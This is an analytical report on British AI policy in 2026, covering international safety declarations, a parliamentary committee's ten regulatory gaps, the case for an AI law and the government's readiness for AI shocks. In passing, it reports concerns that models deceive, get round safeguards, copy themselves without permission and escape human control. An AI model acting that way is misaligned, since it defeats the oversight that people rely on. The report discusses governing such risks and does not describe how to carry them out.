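Britain had not signed the statement by 22 September, when Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that the government was under pressure to do so. The statement remained open to other leaders, so Burnham could have signed later, but his office did not mention it when announcing the Manchester Compact.

The gap is odd because his first three principles closely resemble what the signatories wanted. He may have preferred to launch his own plan, which he did that same week. The words "mandatory pre-deployment testing" would also have been awkward for a government with no law requiring it.

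#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, mostly by video. Burnham took part, but it is hard to establish whether he signed because official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

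Britain probably did sign. The Canadian page carried a note that the list of signatories was still open and "being updated", and the Dutch version looks like a later one. Its text also differs slightly, adding verification to the urgent priorities. But the Dutch list omits one company on the Canadian list, Sakana AI, so the changes were not limited to adding late signatories. Downing Street's account of the meeting does not mention a signature. Stanciuc (2026) still counted six countries in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* on the evening of 10 November, perhaps from the first list.

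If Britain signed, it has already joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in making many of the commitments that Burnham wants from the G20. The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All participants agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format.

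The declaration leaves developers a lot of discretion, though. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

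The two declarations give Burnham a modest base for an agreement. Eight of the G20's 19 countries have signed at least one of them, counting from the first list for the Call for Control and the longer list for Paris. The other eleven include the United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia.

#### The American–Chinese talks and the UN

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side put that in a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*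 (2026).

The United States and China had agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue could help Burnham, who could ask the rest of the G20 to endorse any agreement it produces, but it could also make his involvement unnecessary if the two governments prefer to settle the subject between themselves.

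Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His deadline falls four days before the Manchester summit. The UN includes the countries that the G20 leaves out, but it would have to satisfy many more governments. It would be sensible to make the two texts compatible, for instance by using AISI's standards in both, because otherwise a government that dislikes one set of negotiations can claim to be waiting for the other.

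### What Washington and Beijing might refuse

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. The two countries' past statements and actions are a reasonable guide to what each would object to.

Trump's September post dismissing guardrails suggests that he would reject the plan entirely, but major American laboratories agreed a set of safety commitments with the White House that same month. LaCasse reports that the laboratories have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until 31 January to set up internal controls and independent committees to review compliance. The penalty for missing a deadline is unknown.

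So the American objection would probably be to foreigners choosing the evaluators, or seeing a model before American officials have finished with it, rather than to outside evaluation itself. The administration also treats the AI race with China as a national priority, and would probably refuse any rule that slowed American companies unless it could be sure that Chinese companies were slowing too.

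China's public language is closer to Burnham's. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An official journal would be very unlikely to print that if the leadership thought the subject foolish, but China may still refuse to let foreign experts into its laboratories.

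Burnham's fourth principle may be the hardest for China to accept. Chinese companies make the best open models, and a rule that kept frontier models "out of the hands of bad actors" could stop them from publishing their most capable ones. Chinese officials might also ask who would decide which actors were bad, and they would have reason to refuse if it was a group of Western governments.

They may not see Britain as neutral either. In the speech promoting his G20 plan, Burnham also announced that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). AISI relies on American companies for most of the models it tests. Britain has real expertise, but it is harder to convince China than Canada that this expertise is neutral.

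Neither the United States nor China can easily check what the other is doing in private, and this is the hardest problem. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification, meaning ways to tell from the chips how a country is using its computing power. Reliable methods could let the two countries limit the training of new models without inspecting each other's code. Governments would need to develop and test these methods first, so they are unlikely to be ready for a summit in November 2027. But an agreement there to fund the work would be a concrete result, and it wouldn't require the two sides to trust each other.

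### Whether a principle would change what developers do

Developers already accept that people should control AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all signed a promise to support human control within a week of Burnham's warning. OpenAI's staff let its tests continue in June despite an alarm because they misjudged how serious the problem was, not because they rejected the principle. A G20 declaration that repeated the principle would not have specified when to stop the tests.

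The best argument for an international agreement is that it could change what companies expect of their rivals. A laboratory that wants to spend three more months on safety may not do so if it thinks competitors will use the time to overtake it. If every laboratory had to wait, each would lose less by waiting. But this works only if they believe the others are complying, so an agreement without verification would do very little to reassure them, especially those most worried about being overtaken.

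Vague agreements sometimes become more specific later. A minister can cite one when proposing a law, and a government that has accepted a principle may find it harder to object to a proposed test of it. Countries might also move faster after a serious accident if they already had a text and a working group. These benefits are real but slow, and de Zoete and Burnikell's letter gives little reason to think there is plenty of time.

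If the two largest powers refuse to agree to anything substantive, a less ambitious agreement among other countries is still possible. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help advance cooperation among middle powers, countries with some influence over AI but no hope of dominating it. They could agree to recognise one another's test results and to require the same tests before a model went on sale in any of their markets, since a company would find it harder to ignore fifteen medium-sized customers than one.

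Even then, the companies could keep their best models for the American market or use them only internally. The middle powers' tests would cover neither case, and self-improvement would happen first in internal use.

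## Parliament's case for an AI law

Burnham could introduce a British law on frontier AI without American or Chinese agreement. Twelve days before his warning, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for legislation in *Guardrails for growth*. The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Most of them involve the government being able to ask a frontier AI company to do something but not require it.

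### The inquiry

Byrne's committee had been taking evidence on AI and the workforce since at least April. On 22 September it published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on AI security. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gives examples of questions the MPs might ask, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, and what would stop competition between companies or countries from driving down safety standards.

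The hearing on 13 October had three panels, an hour apart. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the first panel included Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards, who both used to work at OpenAI. Policy chiefs from the four companies came next. Henry de Zoete of AISI then appeared with two senior civil servants, Cat Little of the Cabinet Office and Alexandra Jones of the business department.

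The next day Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also published his statement that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Byrne wanted new rules and so had a reason to put it starkly, but his account fits everything ministers had written that autumn.

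The committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. The committee plans further reports and will keep the inquiry open so that it can return to questions the government leaves unanswered. The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, which gives it until mid-January.

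### The ten gaps

The MPs wrote that AI could bring Britain large benefits, but that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". They made recommendations on every gap they identified.

Companies currently set their own thresholds for how much risk is too much. The committee's first proposal is that the government set these thresholds and answer to Parliament for them. This will be difficult. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Ministers could probably agree that nobody should release a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. A threshold for loss of control is harder to write, since testers have no accepted way to measure it. But the other remedies depend on some definition, because an official who orders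 a company to stop must be able to explain what it did wrong.

The committee's second remedy is a statutory power for the government to access models. To be useful, this power would have to cover more than the public version. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for its Zero Energy test, which required the developer's cooperation. A law would also have to set the date of access.

The third is independent verification of companies' safety claims. The MPs also think Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe and work as promised. That could pay for a lot of expertise, but it could also create an industry of checkers who depend on developers for their fees and may hesitate to fail a client they hope will hire them again. If Parliament wants verification to be independent, it may have to let someone other than the developer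 choose the checker.

The fourth gap, weak control over what companies do before release, may be the most important. The committee wants controls on training and internal use, and enforceable containment rules. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) said that all of the summer's incidents "arose in testing or development environments". A law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered any of them. It would also not cover recursive self-improvement, which could progress far before a company sold anything.

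Developers would also have to produce evidence of safety before release. Today a tester has to find a problem, but under this rule the company would have to show that there wasn't one, much as a drug manufacturer does. The effect would depend on the standard of proof. A company might meet a lenient standard with a well-written document, while a strict one could keep much more capable systems off the British market for years, given the lack of evidence that de Zoete and Burnikell described.

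The committee wants companies to be legally required to report incidents. Its September questions to the companies suggest that the duty would be broad, since they mention deceptive behaviour, models getting round safeguards, models copying themselves without permission, and evidence that human control may be failing. All of these can happen without harming anyone, so a company might have to report an incident before it caused harm.

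The seventh gap is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. This power would settle such disputes, but an official who used it wrongly could seriously damage a company. One solution would be an emergency order that expired after a few weeks unless a court renewed it.

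"Irreversible release" means publishing a model's weights. The committee wants stronger safeguards for it and is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. British law can do little about weights published in China. It could regulate British companies that host these models or build products on them, but this would mainly affect law-abiding users.

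The ninth gap concerns who is liable when AI causes harm and how victims get compensation. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026 by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, found that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A council that buys a faulty system may therefore have to compensate residents for a fault it had no means of finding. Liability has the advantage that nobody needs to predict the harm, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one.

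Finally, the MPs want better protection for whistleblowers. British employment law already protects some of them, but it does little for a researcher in San Francisco. This protection matters more while the law has other gaps, because if companies don't have to report incidents, the government may learn of one only from an employee.

### Five kinds of law

The committee did not think one measure would be enough, so it recommended combining five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

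The general duty would change the way the law works the most. A targeted rule requires a specific action, such as reporting an incident within 24 hours, which an inspector can easily check. But Parliament has to think of the danger before it can write the rule, whereas a general duty would require companies to take reasonable steps even against harms that no MP had imagined. British health and safety law has worked in roughly this way since 1974. However, a developer may not know what counts as reasonable until a court decides, and the court would have little settled practice in frontier AI to draw on.

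The MPs therefore asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. This is sensible, but a reluctant government could spend a year writing the strategy instead of legislating.

### The gaps and the four principles

After questioning Burnham on 30 November, Byrne wrote that his committee's report had already set out many of the Prime Minister's principles. The table compares those principles with the report. Its last column covers only law aimed at frontier AI, though general law on data protection, negligence or computer misuse may apply to particular cases.

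| Gap | Do the four principles share the aim? | Legal force now |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined harms and acceptable risks | No | None |
| No statutory access to models | Partly: verification requires access | None; companies volunteer it |
| No independent verification | Yes: independent verification | None |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Partly: control | None |
| No required evidence before release | Partly: independent verification | None |
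| No mandatory incident reporting | Yes: transparency | None |
| No power to stop | Partly: control | None |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Partly: AI for good | None |
| Inadequate liability and redress | No | Some general law |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No | Some general employment law |

Burnham's principles clearly share the committee's aim on two of the ten gaps, partly share it on five and do not address the other three. Byrne's claim is fair if "many" means that the two documents cover similar concerns, but the principles leave out most of what the committee asked for. For example, Burnham wants people to be able to intervene when an AI system goes wrong. A company could satisfy that by giving its own engineers an off switch, whereas the MPs want a public authority to be able to use one when the engineers disagree.

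The three gaps that the principles don't address are the ones that matter most after something has gone wrong, or when someone inside a company wants to prevent it. The omission may reflect the principles' purpose. The Prime Minister's Office presented them as something for nations to rally behind, and compensation for a British claimant is an unlikely subject for a G20 summit. If so, the government also needs a separate domestic policy.

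Burnham's ideas resemble the committee's, but he may not have taken them from it. The Call for Control had asked for independent evaluation in September, and Amodei had been making similar proposals. By late November, anyone writing a short list of principles for AI safety would probably have included control, transparency and outside checks.

### The government's position since 2024

Before the 2024 election, a committee of MPs told the next government to be ready to legislate on AI. Computer Weekly quoted the MPs as being concerned by reports that developers were not giving the institute the access they had promised at Bletchley. The committee asked ministers to name any models the institute had been unable to access and to explain why. Ed Davey asked Burnham about much the same problem more than two years later.

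Labour won that election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government's plans for legislation, set out in the King's Speech in July 2024, were more tentative, and no bill followed. By the new year ministers were talking mainly about growth. On 29 January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, sent the final version of an international report on AI safety to Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle (2025) opened the covering letter with a plan "to accelerate growth and improve living standards nationwide".

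MPs and peers kept raising the subject. In December 2025, the MP Iqbal Mohamed argued that existing rules assume a person provides the service and that someone can audit what they did. He saw no equivalent way to enforce the rules when an AI tool provides the service (Hansard, 2025). On 4 June 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond asked the government for its assessment of the case for a "cross-sector AI regulation bill" (Hansard, 2026). Such a bill would cover AI wherever people use it, from recruitment to policing, so it would be much broader than what Labour had promised in 2024.

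The summer's incidents changed the government's tone more than its policy. In the September statement, Narayan told Parliament that the public and the country's security could be in serious danger if AI's capabilities outran the techniques for controlling it. Twelve weeks later, the AISI directors wrote to Burnham with a similar warning. Narayan had not said how Britain might reach that point, but the directors thought the current course could lead there.

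Burnham proposed to act through existing bodies and did not mention an AI bill. He announced that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He would also consider whether to strengthen protections through the cyber-security framework, a forthcoming statutory code of practice or NCSC guidance.

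Narayan argued that good security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He is probably right, since many of the mistakes were ordinary. But this also supports the case for a law, because the companies knew, or could have known, about good practice and nobody could require them to follow it. He also acknowledged that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber-security standards, which, if true, means that meeting those standards was not enough.

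A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This was a clear rejection of a ban, but a ban is a far bigger step than a duty to report incidents.

Ministers left open whether they would take less drastic measures. In his reply to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan was "happy to confirm" that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation. He enclosed an article he had published in The Times and wrote that it set out the government's approach. His reply neither promised a bill nor ruled one out.

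Narayan seemed more comfortable talking about defences. At the end of September, Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (2026) reported that he wanted Britain to take a lead in dealing with AI's threats. In early October he complained of too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster and called for a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Two months later the Prime Minister warned of a dangerous tipping point.

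The day after Burnham's warning, Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, noted that Labour was still refusing to commit to new laws, and that "principles are not laws". Ministers have not ruled out an AI bill but apparently want an international agreement first. In a little over two years, Labour has gone from promising binding rules to treating them as one option among many, while its advisers have become more worried.

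### The case for voluntary arrangements

The government has good reason to be cautious about legislating. Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. Britain created its institute in 2023 without an Act of Parliament, and within three years it was testing most of the important models. A bill introduced in the new year might not become law until 2028, and it would then need a regulator, staff and detailed rules. By that time, its definition of AI could easily be out of date.

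Cooperation also gives AISI information that is difficult to demand by law. A company that trusts its testers may explain how a model was trained, or mention a strange result it doesn't yet understand. If those testers could fine it, its lawyers would want to check every message. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a "delicate path" between keeping Britain in touch with AI development and answering louder calls for regulation.

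The third argument is growth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. The top of that range would mean up to £38 billion of extra output a year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. By the same arithmetic, the bottom would mean about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years.

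By these estimates, a law that held back all of AI's benefits by one year would leave the economy roughly £12 billion to £40 billion smaller at the end of the decade than it could have been. A law on frontier models is unlikely to delay all of them, because accountants and hospitals can still get a great deal out of last year's model. The cost would probably be a small fraction of these sums, though still noticeable.

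The last argument is that British law has limited reach. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it can't send inspectors to a data centre in Texas. If the conditions were too strict, a company could launch its best models elsewhere, and Britain would lose both those models and the goodwill that currently gives AISI access to models before release.

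On growth, the committee replies that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that the summer's incidents damaged that trust. This argument is more convincing for organisations such as hospitals and banks, which have to justify their choices to patients, customers and regulators and would find that easier if someone had checked the model. Many individuals, though, use technology they don't much trust because it is useful. Better rules would therefore probably help adoption where mistakes have serious consequences, but the committee did not show that they would help everywhere.

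Its answer on cooperation is stronger. The MPs praised AISI's work and wanted to protect the cooperation behind it, but pointed out that goodwill doesn't guarantee access to new models or disclosure of incidents. Goodwill is most likely to fail when a company has something to hide or a lot of money at stake, which is when the government most needs it. Parliament could also give a separate regulator the power to punish companies and leave AISI as a scientific adviser. Companies would still be more careful about what they told AISI, but perhaps only slightly.

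The MPs offered less on speed and jurisdiction. They accepted that regulation must become more flexible, which probably means an Act that gives ministers or a regulator power to update detailed rules. Such an Act would make it harder for Parliament to control them. On jurisdiction, *Guardrails for growth* deals mainly with domestic measures, and the committee published a separate call for evidence on a global AI safety convention in 2027.

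The limited reach of British law weakens some of the ten remedies much more than others. Parliament would struggle to control training in California, but it could require anyone selling a frontier model in Britain to report serious incidents wherever they happened. The European Union already imposes a similar duty on American companies. Google DeepMind is also based in London, so Parliament can regulate at least one leading developer directly. Reporting would cost the companies little, and ministers could pass a short bill on it much faster than one covering all ten gaps. There seems to be no good reason to wait for the G20 before passing the short bill.

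### Other pressure for legislation

Before the Business Committee's inquiry began, Onwurah had written to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face. Her letter, which the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 4 September, asked whether the government believed that voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident" or was considering new statutory requirements. She asked for a reply by 18 September. Narayan's statement to Parliament, three days after her letter, covered the incident at length but did not answer that question.

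Onwurah also objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two. At the October hearing, Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street. Neither appointment shows that anyone behaved badly, and people who know both sides can make cooperation easier. But a voluntary arrangement depends heavily on personal relationships, and outsiders have no good way to tell when an official has been too accommodating.

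Some opposition politicians support tougher rules. Jonathan Berry, AI minister under Sunak, has called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, along with tests and off switches, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Lord Holmes has pressed for a cross-sector bill, and Davey used Prime Minister's Questions to raise AISI's access to models. None of this commits the Conservatives or the Liberal Democrats to voting for any particular bill, but Labour has a large majority and could pass one without them.

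On 17 November, the day before the Business Committee published its report, organisations including Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and the 5Rights Foundation wrote to press Burnham on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them. They drew on the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report, which described AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The government's response to that report had been due three days before the letter but had not appeared.

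The organisations asked for an AI bill with duties on everyone involved in making and using AI, and an independent regulator. They also wanted a ban on uses incompatible with human rights, ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and no exemptions that would weaken people's protection.

A law designed around loss of control would do little for them. For example, a council could use a simple, ten-year-old program to decide which benefit claims to investigate. The program could treat one group unfairly even while under full human control, in the sense that it did exactly what its designers intended. AISI would have no reason to test it, because it would be far less advanced than frontier AI. None of Burnham's four principles mentions discrimination, privacy or redress, although the Business Committee included digital rights among its five approaches.

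Ministers could put both sets of demands into one bill. This would attract more supporters, but it would also affect almost every employer and public body in the country, and they would all want a say in the wording. Separate bills would let Parliament deal with frontier AI sooner, but the rights groups would have good reason to fear that theirs would never arrive, since they have already seen one promised AI law come to nothing.

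## Assessments of whether the government is prepared

Burnham's warning raised the question of whether his own government was ready for what he described. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* discusses how ministers could handle the risks. In the think tank's podcast *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, Alex Hern of The Economist discussed what the Prime Minister, "or anyone else", could do to prepare for the next AI shock. No single government can prevent every AI shock, although it can limit the damage.

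The term "AI shock" has no settled meaning, and people who disagree about readiness are often worried about different events. Four are worth separating:

- an attack on public services, in which somebody uses AI against the state
- sudden job losses, if employers adopt AI faster than the people they dismiss can find other work
- market trouble, such as a fall in AI companies' shares that spreads to banks and pension funds
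- a jump in capability, when a new model can do far more than officials expected

A jump in capability could cause any of the others. But share prices might also collapse because AI had disappointed investors, so a government that planned only for rapid progress could still be unprepared.

### Kendall's criticism

The most detailed criticism came from inside the Labour Party. In *Prepare or decline*, Liz Kendall (2026) argued that Britain would succeed with AI only if the government made it a top priority, and that "this has not been the case so far". Kendall was Technology Secretary until July, when Burnham broke up her department. She was probably a backbencher when she wrote the article, since she signed it only as an MP and criticised the government more openly than a serving minister could.

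She last edited the article at 11:19 on the morning of the hearing, more than three hours before Burnham's warning became news. Her complaint was therefore about his first four months in office, and she could not have taken the warning or the new AI Cabinet Committee into account. Burnham met some of her demands that afternoon, at least in words. She had asked for more transparency about powerful models, independent verification of companies' safety claims and openness about serious incidents, and two of his four principles are close to these demands.

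She was clearer than he was on recursive self-improvement. She wrote that AI that helps to improve AI is "critical to its value and purpose", but that people "must not be taken out of the loop altogether". Most of what METR found at Anthropic would meet that condition, because people there still directed the research. But the word "altogether" means a company could technically meet it by keeping one employee to approve each new model without understanding it.

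Her claim about priorities has some support. Khan noted that Burnham had previously said he had to be persuaded to give AI its own Cabinet minister. But he did appoint one, and he moved the institute and the AI Taskforce into the centre of government. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which rights groups sent to Burnham in November, also called AI "a major priority for the Government", and the groups had no reason to flatter ministers. Burnham most likely valued AI from the start as a source of growth and gave its dangers higher priority only much later.

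Kendall was also dissatisfied with the growth policy. She compared a £6 billion boost for shipbuilding, which the Chancellor had announced at the Labour conference, with the £500 million Sovereign AI fund for British start-ups. The shipbuilding money is twelve times the size of the fund, but just under four times the AI total if it includes the £1.1 billion AI hardware plan she also mentioned. Shipbuilding and start-ups also need public money for different reasons, since private investors already fund many AI companies. The comparison shows that ministers can find large sums when they want to, but it is weak evidence of how highly they rank AI.

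An extra £6 billion would not make Britain a rival to the United States in AI. By her figures, American venture capitalists invested $194 billion in AI last year, more than six times as much as those in Britain and the European Union combined. The extra money would be roughly 4% of the American total, and she proposed it over an unstated period. Her better argument was that Britain will have more say in how other countries use AI if they depend on British AI companies for something.

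Kendall had lost her job in the reorganisation she was criticising, which may be relevant. She regretted that there was "no longer a dedicated department" to drive the work, and most ministers would probably say the same of a department they had run. But she also knew what the department had done. Wilson, who had no such stake, had reached a similar view in July.

### An AI minister in every department

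Kendall's main proposal was a named AI minister in each department, responsible for a strategy on the opportunities and risks. She modelled this on Brexit, when every department had a minister for leaving the European Union. Departments would link their strategies to the next Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets their budgets for several years.

The advantage is that somebody would have to think about AI in departments where it is nobody's main job. An AI minister at the Department for Work and Pensions might ask how the department would take new claims if its website was down for a fortnight, and how many claims to expect if call centres cut half their staff. Narayan could ask these questions from the Cabinet Office, but he would know less about the answers and would also have to question every other department.

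Burnham would risk just adding a line to the job titles of already busy ministers. The Brexit comparison also suggests that named ministers are not enough. The Brexit ministers had a deadline, and for most of that period a separate department coordinated their work. AI has no deadline, and Burnham has abolished the nearest thing to a coordinating department. The AI Cabinet Committee could take on some of that role if it meets often enough and has staff to follow up its decisions.

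### Principles and laws

Khan, the political editor of the news outlet Zeteo UK, complained in a video on 1 December that ministers had refused only weeks earlier to commit to an AI bill or an AI regulator, despite Labour's manifesto promise. As evidence that some insiders agreed, he cited Jonathan Schwarz, a former DeepMind researcher who had told Zeteo UK in October that the industry was "past the stage" of regulating itself voluntarily.

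The facts in this argument are easy to confirm, and Burnham's four principles don't change them. Khan had good evidence that Labour had not kept a promise, and the resulting gap in the law leaves ministers less able to control the companies. But the video's title, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, claims much more, and legislation is only one part of being prepared. A country with a strict AI law could still take weeks to restore its benefits system after an attack that a country with no AI law would recover from in a day.

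Kendall appeared to disagree. She called it an "uncomfortable truth" that the most powerful models are in the United States and China, and warned against relying on British law to deal with the worst risks. If AI was really going to kill people, she wrote, "it can just as easily do it from abroad". She also wanted to protect Britain's "pragmatic system of regulation" as the country drew closer to the European Union.

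Kendall and Khan disagreed less than it appears. Kendall rejected the idea that British law *alone* could handle the gravest dangers, but Khan's position did not depend on that idea. They differed more in emphasis. Khan thought the lack of a law was the main failure, whereas Kendall worried that passing one would make politicians "feel good" without achieving much.

Barker's doubt about whether Burnham will keep to his timetable matters more for AI than for most policies, because so much of the plan consists of promises for 2027.

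### Preparations for each kind of shock

The table lists the government's existing arrangements alongside the main gaps its critics have identified. Some of the arrangements were not designed with AI in mind, but ministers would probably use them first.

| Kind of shock | In place | What critics want |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on public services | The NCSC, a review of every department's defences, and an action plan due on 9 December | Stronger defences before an attack; legal duties that cover departments |
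| Sudden job losses | Universal Credit; AI Growth Zones to attract new jobs | A strategy from every department (Kendall) |
| Market trouble | The Bank of England, deposit protection and advice to open a second account | Protection that works if the whole banking system fails |
| Jump in capability | AISI, official scenarios and the G20 plan | Progress before November 2027 (Kendall); a law and a regulator (Khan) |

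#### Attacks on public services

Ministers had themselves warned of this risk before the DWP attack came to light. Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that on 12 October Narayan warned that AI posed a growing danger to cyber defences and that autonomous systems could have serious consequences. He also announced the National Cyber Action Plan, which was still unpublished when the attack came to light 45 days later.

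This is evidence of both foresight and slowness, but it doesn't show that the plan would have stopped the attack, since departments usually need months or years to act on a new strategy. The government's admission in January that its approach to its own security had failed is better evidence that it was unprepared, because ministers had a reason to play that failure down.

The attack is mixed evidence of the government's preparedness. Staff noticed it and closed the portals, and the department said regular payments would continue. An attack that stopped those payments would have been a much larger emergency, because the DWP's budget is nearly £900 million a day, based on Khan's figure of about £320 billion for 2025–26. But the online services were still down on the fifth day, a long time for someone trying to make a first claim.

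#### Sudden job losses

Kendall thought jobs were "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern", though she found it understandable that public debate had concentrated on threats to human survival. She expected some jobs to decline and others to vanish, as they had with earlier general-purpose technologies. She thought Britain was more exposed than most countries because services make up so much of its economy. She also credited AI with creating jobs at new start-ups and at companies such as Sage and Wayve.

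The research so far supports a gradual change more than a shock. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Neither study is about Britain, and evidence from 2026 cannot rule out a sudden loss of jobs later if models become able to do whole jobs and employers all notice at about the same time.

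Universal Credit would be Britain's main protection for people who lose their jobs to AI. Its online system largely coped when almost a million people applied in the second half of March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. However, the pandemic was temporary, and the government paid employers to keep staff whose jobs were expected to return. A bookkeeper replaced by an AI system would need a different job and possibly two years of training. Universal Credit would help with the rent in the meantime but would do little to provide the training.

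The DWP attack exposed another weakness, because nobody could make a new claim online during the closure. In an ordinary month such an attack inconveniences existing claimants, but if it coincided with sudden job losses and a surge in new claims, it could leave hundreds of thousands of people without any income. Officials therefore have reason to plan for the two shocks together, and perhaps to keep a way of taking claims that does not depend on the website.

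Burnham told Byrne that AI would help productivity, but he did not mention job losses in his statement, and none of his four principles deals with them. The omission is understandable because he was answering a question about cyberattacks and control. But if Kendall is right that job losses are the more immediate danger, Burnham left that danger out of his most important speech on AI.

#### Market trouble

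People use this term for two different problems. One is an attack on a bank that stops customers from reaching their money. In an article on Narayan's advice, Woollacott warned that AI-related disruption could leave millions of people without access to their cash. The other is a financial crisis, in which investors lose confidence and the value of shares or loans collapses.

A crash and an outage need different preparations. Deposit protection repays customers, up to a limit, when a bank fails. It does nothing for someone whose bank is solvent but offline, which is the problem Narayan's second account is meant to solve. In a crash, the Bank of England might have to lend to banks that could not borrow elsewhere. The Bank has experience of this and would not need to know much about AI to do it.

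It would help to know how heavily British banks and pension funds had invested in AI companies. Kendall's programme would also increase the state's exposure. If the government bought large stakes in British AI start-ups, any losses would come at the same time as private investors' losses, and just when it needed to spend more on benefits. The Treasury should count this risk when it compares AI with shipbuilding, though it is not a decisive objection to backing the start-ups.

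#### A jump in capability

In July, before the hearing, Aldane reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, had developed five scenarios for how AI might progress. The office described them as "a structured way of exploring plausible AI futures".

To stress-test a policy, officials assume that one of the scenarios has come true, ask whether the policy would still work, and then do the same for the other scenarios. The G20 plan would be a good policy to test this way. If AI improved slowly, an agreement in November 2027 might come early enough, but if a company took people out of AI development that spring, the leaders would meet too late and officials would need another way to respond before then.

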